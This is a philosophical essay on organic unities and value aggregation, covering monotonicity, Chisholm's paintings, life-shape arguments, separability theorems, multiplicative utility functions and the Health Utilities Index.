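Moore's argument about punishment appeals mainly to people who believe in retribution, and his argument about the landscape requires us to compare differences in value. Chisholm, who shared Brentano's belief in the value of variety, found a case against summation that requires only two rankings. Suppose that contemplating a certain painting is slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music. If we add a second painting, exactly like the first, to each, many people would say that the music and a painting together are better than the two identical paintings.

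Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde* ("Organic wholes and contextualism about final value"), points out a similar reversal with cutlery. A spoon is generally more useful than a knife, but a spoon and a knife are better than two spoons. Cutlery is valuable only as a means, but Chisholm thought the same can be true of things worth having for their own sake.

### Why no scale can add up the paintings

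Carlson uses Chisholm's case as a counterexample to monotonicity, the condition that *a* is better than *b* if and only if *a* together with *c* is better than *b* together with *c*. Length meets the corresponding condition, because laying the same rod at the end of each of two others doesn't change which is longer.

Let *a* be contemplating the first painting, *b* listening to the music and *c* contemplating the second painting. Suppose we want to give each experience, and each pair of experiences, a number that ranks them correctly, and we also want the number of a pair to be the sum of its members' numbers. These two aims conflict:

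1. The painting is better than the music, so *a* must have a higher number than *b*.
2. If we add the number of *c* to both, *a* + *c* is still higher than *b* + *c*.
3. The two paintings must therefore have a higher number than the music and a painting.
4. But the music and a painting are the better pair, so they should have the higher number.

For example, if each painting is worth 10 and the music 9, the two paintings add up to 20 and the painting and music to 19, which is the wrong order. Changing the value of the second painting doesn't help, because that painting belongs to both pairs and its value cancels out, as the value of consciousness did in Moore's example.

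A similar reversal occurs in the world of four goods if a fifth good, worth 11, is available. Alone, the fifth good is better than the fourth, which is worth 10. But adding the fourth good to the other three completes the set and gives a total of 100, while adding the fifth gives only 41.

Carlson suggests that we could define an organic unity as a whole that involves a violation of monotonicity, at least if we assume, as Moore did, that parts keep their values. He rejects Moore's definition because it relies on sums, and a claim about a sum is meaningful only if it is true on every scale that fits the facts. Suppose all we know is that a whole is better than *a*, and that *a* is better than *b*. One scale could give them 5, 3 and 2, and another 5, 4 and 3. The parts add up to the whole on the first scale but not on the second. According to Carlson, modern measurement theory implies that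 we can meaningfully add values only if every whole is worth the sum of its parts. The claim that there are organic unities in Moore's sense would then be either false or meaningless.

This is a good objection if we have to construct the scale by combining things, as we do with length. But a scale based on gambles between whole outcomes avoids the problem. Once we have also chosen a zero, we can meaningfully say that two goods are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone, though whether this is true may depend on the zero. Carlson's definition needs neither gambles nor a zero, but it uses only an order, so we can't use it to work out how much value a whole would lose.

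### Punishing the wrong person

Carlson borrows a variant of Moore's punishment example from the philosopher Sven Danielsson. In one outcome, Ada commits a crime and a court punishes her. In the other, Bo commits the same crime and the court still punishes Ada. The crime is equally bad in itself whoever commits it. If the crime is worth −50 and the punishment −20, both outcomes add up to −70, but the second seems clearly worse.

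This also violates monotonicity, because the two crimes are equally bad until we add the same punishment to both. Unlike Moore, Danielsson doesn't need to assume that a guilty person's suffering improves anything. People who think Ada's punishment is bad even if she is guilty can still think it is worse if she is innocent.

A utilitarian could reply that punishing innocent people frightens everyone else and damages trust in the courts. To exclude these effects, we can suppose that nobody but Ada and Bo ever learns the truth, and that Ada suffers equally in both outcomes. Some hedonists will then say that the outcomes are equally bad. But more people will probably still see a difference here than would think it better for a murderer on an island to be miserable, so this case is stronger evidence for organic unities than Moore's version.

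### Can the conditional account restore addition?

Carlson credits H. J. Paton and Jonas Olson with pointing out that the conditional account, on which parts can change their values, could still allow us to derive the value of a whole from the values of its parts. The first painting may be better than the music in most situations, but the music may become better than the first painting when it accompanies the second. Monotonicity could then hold within each situation, even though the ranking changes between situations.

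Carlson objects that this requires the music's value to change relative to the first painting's. The second painting might instead become more valuable when combined with the music, or less valuable when combined with its duplicate. Either change would explain why the varied pair is better, but the first painting would still be better than the music, so monotonicity would fail again. Carlson sees no reason to say that it is the music's value that changes, except to save monotonicity. Brown raises a similar difficulty by asking whether John's pleasure or Mary's pain becomes worse.

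In Danielsson's example, the required change is also hard to believe. Ada's crime would have to become less bad than Bo's because the court punished Ada. It is more natural to say that the two crimes are still equally bad and that Ada's punishment is less bad if she is guilty.

Another problem arises if the court punishes nobody. The two crimes are then equally bad, so monotonicity implies that combining either with Ada's punishment would be equally bad. But punishing the innocent is worse than punishing the guilty even when nobody does either. A defender of the conditional account could answer that only things that exist in a situation have value there, so there is nothing to compare.

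Carlson considers this a drastic solution, because we often compare things that can't both exist, such as Cecil's being happy at noon and Cecil's being unhappy at noon. Comparing the value of his happiness in one situation with the value of his unhappiness in another requires a scale that covers both situations, which brings back the earlier problems. Without such a scale, there may be too few combinations to measure anything. Suppose there are three goods, *a*, *b* and *c*, and only *b* and *c* exist together. If the pair is best, followed by *a*, *b* and *c* in that order, we can give them the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2, which make the pair worth the sum of its parts. But 10, 4, 3 and 2 fit the ranking equally well, and they make the pair worth more than that sum.

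Carlson concludes that the conditional account has hardly any advantage over Moore's in measuring value. It may have other advantages, and Olson argues that it fits better with the attitudes we should have toward valuable things. Carlson also describes maximising consequentialism, the theory that we should produce as much value as possible, as the standard example of a theory that presupposes additive measurement. This seems too strong. We need to rank whole outcomes to choose the best one, and we also need to rank gambles between them to choose under uncertainty. Chisholm's case does not rule out either ranking.

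### Boredom

A defender of summation can deny that variety is good for its own sake. Lack of variety causes boredom, and Feldman has used such effects to defend hedonism. If people enjoy the second painting less because they have just seen one exactly like it, contemplating it may be worth only 3 instead of 10. The two identical paintings then add up to 13, while the music and a painting add up to 19, so simple addition gives the right ranking and there is no organic unity.

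In *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, Lemos (2010) argues that the importance of variety is nevertheless a serious problem for summation. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* cites Lemos and Chisholm for an example of two lives with the same number of days. Every day in one life is as good as the corresponding day in the other, but one person does the same thing every day and the other has suitably different days. Boredom would make the repetitive days worse, so it can't explain a difference in value between lives whose days are equally good.

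The example may still mislead us if we can't help imagining that the repetitive life is dull. *The Reified Referent* makes a related objection to a recent theory on which near-duplicate experiences add less and less value. The pleasure of novelty and surprise is already part of how good an experience is for the person having it, so we shouldn't count it again.

We can test Chisholm's judgement by imagining a visitor who forgets the first painting before seeing the second, and who enjoys each as much as if it were the only one. People who still prefer to replace one painting with the slightly less good music must value variety itself. But the preference seems weaker than in the original case, which suggests that boredom explains at least part of the original preference.

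Boredom is a less promising explanation when the goods are of different kinds. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, compares a life containing equal amounts of pleasure, knowledge and achievement with a life that has the same total amount of good, all of it pleasure. If each amount is 10, the second life contains 30 units of pleasure, so it can hardly be boring. Many people would still prefer the first. A hedonist will object that knowledge and achievement have no value of their own. Others may doubt that the units are equal, and may prefer the first life because they tacitly count knowledge for more than 10.

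Lemos also argues that if we accept plausible views about variety, we should reject some arguments about which states have intrinsic value. For instance, it would be a mistake to conclude that looking at a painting is worthless just because looking at a second copy adds no value to an afternoon.

### The cost of sameness

Even if variety is good for its own sake, Chisholm's case implies only that it adds more value than the difference between the painting and the music, which he made small. If the painting is worth 10 and the music 9, variety must add more than 1 for the music and a painting to be better than two paintings. The table gives three values for variety that fit his rankings.

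| Value that variety adds | Music and a painting | Two identical paintings | Share lost if a painting replaces the music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 20 | 5% |
| 11 | 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 81 | 100 | 20 | 80% |

The first row, or something between the first two, is much more plausible than the last. If the last row were correct, a one-in-four chance of hearing the music and seeing a painting, with nothing otherwise, would be better than seeing two identical paintings for certain, and few people would accept that gamble.

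Losing variety can therefore make a whole worse even if each experience in it is as good as before, but the case gives no reason to think that most of the value would be lost. A future could lack variety in far more than its art, though, and judgements about two paintings are a poor guide to the most extreme possibility, the endless repetition of one experience.

### Lives that rise and fall

The order of events can also change while every part stays equally good. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) gives a detailed version of the choice between an improving life and a declining one. The improving life begins with a deprived childhood and years of struggle, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The declining life begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends with disasters and a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would prefer the improving life.

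One objection is that people don't really imagine the two totals as equal. Velleman replies that if we asked people to explain their preference, they would simply say that it is better for a life to improve than to decline. This is weak evidence, since people often don't know why they prefer something.

Velleman also argues that if values added up, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, protecting a life against later misfortunes. He says that nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography thinks its subject is already "fifteen years to the good". This argument isn't decisive either, because many people do regard an unhappy childhood as a permanent loss, and they can do so while thinking that the life may still turn out very well.

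Velleman makes a better case that the relations between events matter. Suppose a politician must choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life. Velleman expects him to be indifferent unless he learns that the later success would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. The upward direction is not enough by itself, either. After years of hard work, winning an election and winning the lottery might improve the politician's well-being equally, but only the election would make the work worthwhile.

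Another of Velleman's examples is a troubled marriage. In one life, ten unhappy years lead to a divorce and then to a happy second marriage. In the other, the couple stay together, and the bad years become the foundation of their later happiness. Even if the two lives are equally good day by day, Velleman prefers the second, because the bad years were not wasted.

Some philosophers accept these examples but doubt that improvement itself is good. Raibley reports several objections from Dale Dorsey. We don't think that pleasures count for more if they come late in a weekend. If a machine produced all the pleasures in a life, it isn't clear that a decline would be any worse than an improvement. Between two lives that are very good throughout, a slight rise or fall may not matter at all. Dorsey thinks that the achievement of long-term aims matters instead, which is good for people but doesn't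 happen at any single moment. If we count such achievements as goods, we can again add up the value of a life, though not by adding up its days. Richard Kraut rejects even this role for the story of a life. In a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, he argues that narrative factors count only when they affect our experience.

Velleman gives no measure of how much the story matters, but one of his remarks allows a rough calculation. He thinks that when people learn from a misfortune, its harm may stop counting against the value of their lives, instead of merely being offset. Suppose the ten bad years of marriage are worth −10 and the happy years that follow are worth 60. If staying together cancels the harm of the bad years, the life is worth 60, and otherwise it is worth 50. Losing the connection between the bad years and the good ones would then remove a sixth of the value. The loss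 would be larger if the bad years were worse, but only because there would be more harm to cancel.

### The James Dean effect

Psychologists have also asked people to rate whole lives. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001), participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added at the end. The researchers named this the "James Dean effect", after the film star who died young. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some years that were bad but less terrible, an effect the researchers named after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn.

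Neither rating is compatible with adding up the value of the years. If a life has 30 years worth 10 each, five more years worth 4 each raise its total from 300 to 320 but lower its average from 10 to about 9.1. Participants may therefore have judged the lives partly by their average quality. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Diener, Wirtz and Oishi found weaker effects when they put the moderately good or bad years in the middle of a life, where they would change the average by the same amount.

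Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, extended this work by showing that even events after a person's death can influence ratings of the life. It is reasonable to think that a person's life's work turned out better if it succeeded after they died, but much stranger to change one's mind about how happy they were. This suggests that people who rate life stories don't carefully separate how good the life was from how well the story ends.

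There is more evidence of such effects for short experiences. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that Chappell describes, people held their hands in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. A longer version added 30 seconds in which the water gradually became warmer but was still unpleasant. When asked which version to repeat, most people chose the longer one. *Affective integration in climate change communication* notes that researchers have since found that the most intense moment and the final moments strongly influence judgements of pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks, and that meta-analysis supports the effect.

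Kahneman and his colleagues thought the participants were mistaken, because adding pain can only make an experience worse. Chappell suggests that the participants may instead have judged the longer experience better as a whole. It is hard to tell, since they may also have remembered the worst part less vividly after the water became warmer. The participants who rated brief life stories for Diener, Wirtz and Oishi didn't have to remember any pain, but they could still have given too little thought to how long each life lasted.

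The hedonist philosopher Ben Bradley thinks that people who believe in the James Dean effect confuse a better story with a better life. As Raibley explains, Bradley holds that an event's value for a person is the difference it makes to the value of that person's life. On this view, if the longer life is worse, the extra years must be bad for James Dean, even if he enjoys them. This is hard to accept, because someone who loved him would hardly want him to die in a crash rather than live through a mildly pleasant retirement.

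Extra years could be good and still add less than the years before them. Chappell thinks that a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even gamble between living to 125 and dying immediately, even if the extra years would be in perfect health. If every year added the same amount, the two options would be equally good, because the gamble also gives 50 more years on average. If Chappell is right, the first 50 years add more value than the next 50 would.

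## Health with one attribute at its worst: when value can be split into separate terms

Decision theorists often describe an option by its attributes, such as the size, price and location of a flat, and ask whether each attribute can be scored separately. Separate scores don't work when one attribute changes how we rank the options for another. For example, many people prefer red wine to white with beef, but white to red with fish. No fixed scores for the two wines can reproduce both preferences, because red would have to score higher than white with beef and lower with fish.

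Some attributes are preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of options that differ only in those attributes does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. *Notes on Separability* (2023) includes a formula for this condition, which for three goods amounts to the following:

(*x*, *y*, *z*) is at least as good as (*x*′, *y*′, *z*) if and only if (*x*, *y*, *z*′) is at least as good as (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′).

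If two options have the same level of the third good, changing that level from *z* to *z*′ in both must not affect which option is better. Mutual preferential independence requires this for every subset of the attributes, and *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes it as one of the most widely used conditions for constructing utility functions.

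John's pleasure in Mary's pain violates the condition, because more pleasure makes things better if he is enjoying a joke and worse if he is enjoying her suffering. Chisholm's paintings violate monotonicity, a similar condition for combining whole goods. But a whole can be an organic unity without any such reversal. If pleasure and the awareness of beauty each make the other far more valuable, more of either may be better in every case.

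### From independence to addition

The economists Wassily Leontief, Gérard Debreu (in 1960) and W. M. Gorman (in 1968) developed the main result. Suppose that at least three attributes matter, that every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest, and that the ranking is continuous, which means roughly that tiny changes never cause sudden jumps in it. Then we can find a scoring function for each attribute such that the better option always has the higher total:

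*f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) + *h*(*z*).

We can see why by building the scores out of trade-offs. Suppose we are ranking flats by size, light and quiet, starting from a basic flat written as (0, 0, 0). We choose a small improvement in size, then find improvements in light and in quiet that make the flats (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally good. Next, we choose the second steps in size and light so that (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are each as good as (1, 1, 0).

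If these steps are to serve as units, flats with the same number of steps must be equally good. In particular, (2, 1, 0) must be as good as (1, 2, 0). Independence guarantees this:

1. A step of light is as good as a step of quiet when size is at 0. By independence, this is also true when size is at 1, so (1, 1, 0) is as good as (1, 0, 1).
2. Since (2, 0, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 0), it is also as good as (1, 0, 1).
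3. Both of these flats have light at 0. If we raise it to 1 in both, they remain equally good, so (2, 1, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1).
4. Exchanging size and light in this argument shows that (1, 2, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1) too.

A full proof extends this to any number of steps and then makes the steps smaller and smaller. Continuity ensures that steps of the right size exist.

The argument uses quiet to compare size with light, so it fails if there are only two attributes. Suppose that the value of two goods is *x* + *y* + *xy*². More of either good is better whatever the level of the other, so each is preferentially independent. The combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and so are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), which all have value 3. If each good had its own score, (3, 1) and (1, 3) would have to be equally good, like the two flats. But their values are 7 and 13, so no separate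 scores can reproduce this ranking.

With two attributes, we therefore need a further assumption to rule out mismatches of this kind, usually the Thomsen condition. With three, independence is enough. If we add a third good worth *z* to the example, one unit of *x* is worth one unit of *z* when *y* is 0, but ten units when *y* is 3. Independence fails because the trade-off between the first and third goods depends on the second.

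Goods that are either present or absent cause another difficulty because they don't come in degrees. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that independence alone guarantees an additive form only if at least three attributes are "solvable", meaning roughly that we can adjust them to compensate for changes in the others. Gonzales gives an example with only two solvable attributes in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. One all-or-nothing good isn't a problem if enough of the others come in degrees. But if every good in a future is either present or absent, independence doesn't guarantee that the ranking of futures has an additive form.

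### Adding up people

Philosophers and economists also apply independence to people. Suppose a town must choose between a library and a swimming pool, and the choice makes no difference to anyone in the next town. It seems we can decide which is better without knowing how well off the people in the next town are. If this is true for every group that a choice leaves unaffected, and the other conditions of the theorem hold, we can rank outcomes by giving each person a score and adding the scores.

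This is one route to the utilitarian practice of adding up people's good. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls it "the separability theorem" and lists it among three arguments by the economist John Harsanyi. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, reinterprets another of the arguments, which uses gambles, as a claim about people's good and examines how far it supports utilitarianism. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, proves a version of the gambles argument. It shows that social utility can be the sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences are all coherent and social preferences agree with any preference that everyone shares.

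Equality is a problem for this approach. Suppose a coin toss decides how well off Ann and Ben will be. Under one policy, both get 100 on heads and 0 on tails. Under another, Ann gets 100 and Ben gets 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of 100 under either policy, so if only individual prospects matter, the policies are equally good. But someone who cares about equality will prefer the first, because neither person ends up worse off than the other.

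Broome's reply is to count unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. If coming second is unfair to the loser, the loser's result under the second policy might be −20 instead of 0. The second policy then gives a total of 80 whichever way the coin lands, compared with an average of 100 for the first, so addition favors the first policy, as the egalitarian wanted. This resembles Zimmerman's search for a hidden part, but it is more convincing here because unfair treatment is plausibly bad for the victim. That would be less plausible if Ann and Ben lived on different planets and never heard of each other.

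We can defend independence against almost any counterexample by redescribing the options, for instance by how well the wine suits the food. But as with Schwarz's revised list of wants, the new description doesn't change the size of any loss.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses separability across times as well as across people. Someone who prefers an improving life to a declining one denies that times are separable but can still accept separability across people. Separability across people, like McTaggart's separate values, places no limit on how much each life could lose.

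### Products that rank like sums

Suppose the value of an outcome is the product of the amounts of three goods, *xyz*. A product seems very different from a sum, but logarithms turn one into the other:

log(*xyz*) = log *x* + log *y* + log *z*.

A logarithm increases with the number inside it, so the product and the sum of logarithms rank all outcomes the same way as long as the three amounts are positive. The table uses base-10 logarithms.

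| Amounts of the three goods | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we treat the last row as worth nothing, reducing one good from 10 to 1 removes a third of the value on the logarithmic scale. On the product scale, it removes 900 out of 999, or about 90%. Two people could use these scales and agree about which of any two certain outcomes is better, but they would disagree about gambles between the first row and the last. On the logarithmic scale, the second row is as good as a two-thirds chance of the first, while on the product scale it is only as good as a 10% chance.

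So even if preferential independence holds, losing one good could remove most of the value. When a ranking is additive, we can give each good its own score, but differences between the total scores may not measure how much better one outcome is than another.

*Notes on Separability* explains that any increasing transformation of a scoring function represents the same ranking, but only linear transformations keep it additive. The additive scores are therefore unique only among sums, apart from the choice of zero and unit, which gives us no reason to prefer a sum to a product. This is easy to miss because the additive scores seem to be the only ones available. A defender of summation can answer that we choose an additive scale for length too, although numbers that multiply when we join two rods would rank lengths just as well. That convention is reasonable if we only want to rank outcomes,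 but if we define shares of value by gambles, we can't also choose the scale by convention.

The product can't be replaced by a sum of logarithms when one of the amounts is 0, because 0 has no logarithm. The outcomes (10, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both have a product of 0, although (10, 10, 1) is much better than (1, 1, 1). How we rank amounts of the first two goods depends on the amount of the third, so preferential independence fails.

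If the value of a life is its length multiplied by its quality, a longer life is better than a shorter one of the same quality when that quality is positive, but worse when it is negative. Some health states may be bad enough to make the quality negative.

Anyone who thinks a future without freedom would be worthless, however good it was in other ways, therefore has to give up independence at the point where freedom disappears. We can test this view by asking whether people with no freedom would still be better off healthy than ill. Most of us would say yes. If so, other goods still matter without freedom, and multiplying by exactly 0 is the wrong model, including for the future as a whole, whose value some writers treat as a product. But this test can't rule out that losing freedom would remove 99.9% of the value. If the third amount in the table fell from 10 to 0.01, the product would fall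 from 1,000 to 1, and more of the other two goods would still be better.

### A formula for gambles

To measure the loss, we need to know how people's preferences between gambles depend on the attributes. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced a condition called utility independence for this purpose. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, suppose a rich person finds moderate health for certain as good as a 70% chance of perfect health and a 30% chance of very poor health. If health is utility independent of wealth, the same person would also find these two options equally good if they were poor.

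Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, showed that a fairly short list of assumptions is enough to make a utility function either additive or multiplicative. With three attributes, we can assume that:

- trade-offs between the first and the second do not depend on the level of the third,
- trade-offs between the first and the third do not depend on the level of the second,
- preferences between gambles on the first do not depend on the levels of the other two.

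Keeney and Howard Raiffa later popularised the resulting formula in a textbook:

1 + *kU* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂)(1 + *kk*₃*u*₃).

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the levels of the attributes, from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best, and *U* is the value of the whole on the same scale. The weight *k*₁ is the value of an outcome in which the first attribute is at its best and the other two are at their worst, and the other weights work the same way. The number *k* describes how the attributes interact, and we find it by requiring *U* to be 1 when all three are at their best.

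Suppose the three attributes are equally important and each has a weight of 0.1. Then *k* must satisfy 1 + *k* = (1 + 0.1*k*)³, so *k* is about 15.4. If one attribute is at its worst level and the other two are at their best, *U* = ((1 + 1.54)² − 1) / 15.4, or about 0.35. The table compares this with two other weights.

| Weight of each attribute | *k* | One at its best | Two at their best | All three at their best | Share lost when the first one falls to its worst |
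|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 | 65% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1 | 13% |

When the weights add up to 1, *k* is 0 and the values add. When they add up to less than 1, the attributes are worth more together than separately, like a knife and fork. When they add up to more than 1, each can partly replace the others, like three torches in a power cut. Keeney's assumptions allow all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether losing one attribute lowers the total value a little or a lot.

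A simple pair of gambles can test whether values add. The first gives an even chance that two attributes will both be at their best or both at their worst. The second guarantees that exactly one of the two will be at its best, with an even chance of either. The gambles have the same structure as the policies for Ann and Ben. Each attribute has a 50% chance of being at its best in either gamble, so if values add, the two gambles must be equally good. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* calls the general condition additive utility independence. If the third attribute is at its worst and each weight is 0.1, the first gamble is worth 0.18 and the second only 0.10. With weights of 0.6, they are worth 0.44 and 0.60, so it is better to be sure of having one of the two.

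If having one of three equal attributes at its worst removes 90% of the value when the other two are at their best, each attribute must have a weight of about 0.009. A world with one attribute at its best and the other two at their worst would then be worth less than 1% of a world with all three at their best. That may be true of the parts of a lock, but it is much harder to believe of health, friendship and knowledge.

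### The Health Utilities Index

Health economists have estimated such a formula for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3, which describes a person's health by eight attributes, each with five or six levels. There are 972,000 possible combinations, far too many to ask about individually. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) provides a formula that covers them all, based on interviews with a random sample of people aged 16 and over in Hamilton, Ontario.

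Feeny, Furlong and Torrance (2018), in *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?*, describe the interviews in more detail. The 504 respondents imagined living in various states of health for the rest of their lives, with their home, income, friends and family unchanged. Each first placed 14 to 18 states on the Feeling Thermometer, a scale from least to most desirable. For four to nine of these states, the interviewer then used a standard gamble, in which the bad outcome was either death or the state with every attribute at its worst.

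The resulting formula gives each level of each attribute a multiplier. The best level always has a multiplier of 1, and lower levels usually have smaller ones. On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1,

value = 1.371 × (the product of the eight multipliers) − 0.371.

Statistics Canada's *Mapping the Washington Group on Disability Statistics Disability Measure* (2025) reprints the multipliers. The worst level of vision has a multiplier of 0.61, so if everything else is perfect, the value of a life without sight is 1.371 × 0.61 − 0.371, or about 0.47. Repeating this calculation for each attribute gives the following results.

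| Attribute at its worst, with the other seven perfect | Multiplier | Value | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.68 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Vision | 0.61 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Hearing | 0.61 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Ambulation (walking) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Dexterity (use of the hands) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Pain | 0.55 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Emotion | 0.46 | 0.26 | 74% |
| Cognition (memory and thinking) | 0.42 | 0.20 | 80% |

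Seven of the eight losses are more than half of the value of perfect health. Together, the eight losses are far too large for each attribute to contribute a separate amount to the total. When every attribute is at its worst, the value is −0.36, which is 1.36 below perfect health. If values added, the eight losses would add up to 1.36, an average of 0.17 each. They add up to 4.84, an average of about 0.60.

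The first loss is therefore much larger than it would be under addition, and later ones are smaller. Losing sight lowers the value from 1 to 0.47. Losing hearing as well lowers it to 0.14, a further fall of 0.33, whereas losing hearing alone would lower it by 0.53. Restoring perfect cognition raises the value by 0.80 for someone otherwise in perfect health, but by only 0.02 for someone whose other attributes are all at their worst.

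All the multipliers are positive, so the index ranks states of health in the same order as the sum of the multipliers' logarithms. With everything else held fixed, the ranking of two levels of vision never depends on how well the person can walk. The index is therefore an empirical example of a ranking that satisfies preferential independence even though losing one attribute can remove most of the value.

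The large losses depend on respondents' values as well as on the choice of a multiplicative formula. Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, describe the procedure for a Japanese version, which closely follows the Canadian one. Respondents value the states with one attribute at its worst and the rest at their best. These values determine the weights, and the researchers then use Keeney and Raiffa's formula to calculate the interaction between the attributes. Most of the values start as ratings on the Feeling Thermometer, which the researchers convert to the scale for gambles. In Japan they estimated the conversion from only three states of health. For one group of respondents, it turns a rating of 0.50 into a value of 0.60, so the exact size of each loss depends partly on this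 step.

The Canadian researchers tested the formula against a second survey, not used to build it. For 73 health states, the agreement between the formula and the directly measured values was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Japanese figure was 0.74, for 53 states. This is good evidence that the formula predicts average answers fairly well, though it does not test each row of the table separately.

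### Where the zero goes

Noto and colleagues analysed answers from 1,037 of the people they interviewed in five Japanese cities. In the Japanese formula, the state with every attribute at its worst has a value of −0.002, almost the same as death, compared with −0.36 in Canada. Of the 774 people whose answers the researchers used to build the formula, 548 considered death worse than that state. We can calculate losses in both countries with death as zero. For Canada, we can also calculate them with the all-worst state as zero, but in Japan the two states are so close in value that the choice makes almost no difference.

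| Attribute at its worst | Canada, death = 0 | Canada, all-worst state = 0 | Japan, death = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 44% | 32% | 54% |
| Vision | 53% | 39% | 58% |
| Hearing | 53% | 39% | 46% |
| Ambulation | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Dexterity | 60% | 44% | 57% |
| Pain | 62% | 45% | 53% |
| Emotion | 74% | 54% | 61% |
| Cognition | 80% | 59% | 63% |

If death is the zero in both countries, losing cognition seems to remove a much larger share of the value of a healthy life for Canadians than for Japanese people. If the zero is instead the state with every attribute at its worst, every loss is larger in Japan. The preferences are the same in both comparisons, so a statement that one attribute is "worth 80%" of a healthy life is incomplete until we specify the zero. Death is the natural choice for comparing treatments that might save lives. It is also the closest match to extinction, which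 Forethought uses as the zero for the future.

### What the respondents were valuing

The worst level of an attribute often differs from its absence. *The Health Utilities Index (HUI®)* describes the worst level of vision as complete blindness, but someone at the worst level of dexterity may still have some use of their hands, although they need help with all tasks. The worst level of emotion is being "so unhappy that life is not worthwhile", which is worse than merely lacking happiness. Pain is bad in itself, so its worst level adds an evil instead of removing a good. The figures for emotion and pain may therefore overstate the loss if happiness or comfort merely disappeared, and the figure for dexterity may understate the effect of losing one's hands.

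The wording for emotion is also puzzling. A life that is not worthwhile shouldn't be better than death for the person living it, but the formula gives it a value of 0.26 if the other attributes are perfect. Perhaps respondents found it hard to imagine someone being so miserable when they could otherwise do everything, or thought the person's family would still want them alive.

Some evidence suggests that respondents considered other people. When interviewers asked what had influenced their decisions, 76% said that the effect on their family life was quite or very important, 69% said the same about the happiness of others, and 89% about their ability to look after themselves. Feeny and colleagues regard the influence of these effects as a strength of the survey, because health matters partly for what it allows people to do. But it seriously complicates the question of what one part contributes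 to a whole. The figure of 53% for sight, for example, probably includes some of the value of things sight makes possible, such as a job or a hobby, as well as its own value as a part of a good life.

Most respondents were also fairly healthy, and Feeny and colleagues accept that people with more experience of illness might give different answers. Someone who has been deaf for years may have found other ways to do what they value, making the loss smaller than a hearing person expects.

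Finally, the multipliers describe average preferences. Half of the respondents said they concentrated on two of the eight attributes, and another 21% on three. Pain was especially important to 49%, vision to 37% and speech to only 7%. An average loss of 80% for cognition could mean that everyone thought a life without memory or thought had 80% less value than a healthy one, or that 60% thought it was worth nothing and the other 40% thought it was worth half as much.

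## Haydn and the oyster: goods that no amount of a lesser good can match

Someone who thinks that a life without thought is worth very little may also think that making it longer wouldn't help. A 1997 case by the philosopher Roger Crisp, reprinted in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*, tests beliefs of this kind. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who wrote wonderful music, was successful, cheerful and popular, and died at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. You ask for Haydn. The angel has been trying to get rid of the oyster life for ages, and offers to make it as long as you like.

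If every year of the oyster's life adds the same small amount of value, you should accept the offer if that life is long enough. Suppose a year as Haydn is worth 1,000 and a year as the oyster is worth 1. Haydn's life is then worth 77,000, and the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than 77,000 years. Making Haydn's years a million times better would only increase the number of years the oyster needs. Many people would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted, and if they are right, no amount of some goods can make up for the absence of others.

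### Higher pleasures and long lives

Knutsson (2016) traces such views back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century. In the best-known version, Mill thought that people who know two pleasures well sometimes value one so highly that they "would not resign it for any quantity of the other" that their nature allows them to enjoy. Davies, in *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures*, points out that we could take this to cover even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure. But few people would give up a lifetime of good meals for one line of poetry. Mill's claim is also limited to what human nature can enjoy, so it doesn't directly apply to 77,000 years of pleasure.

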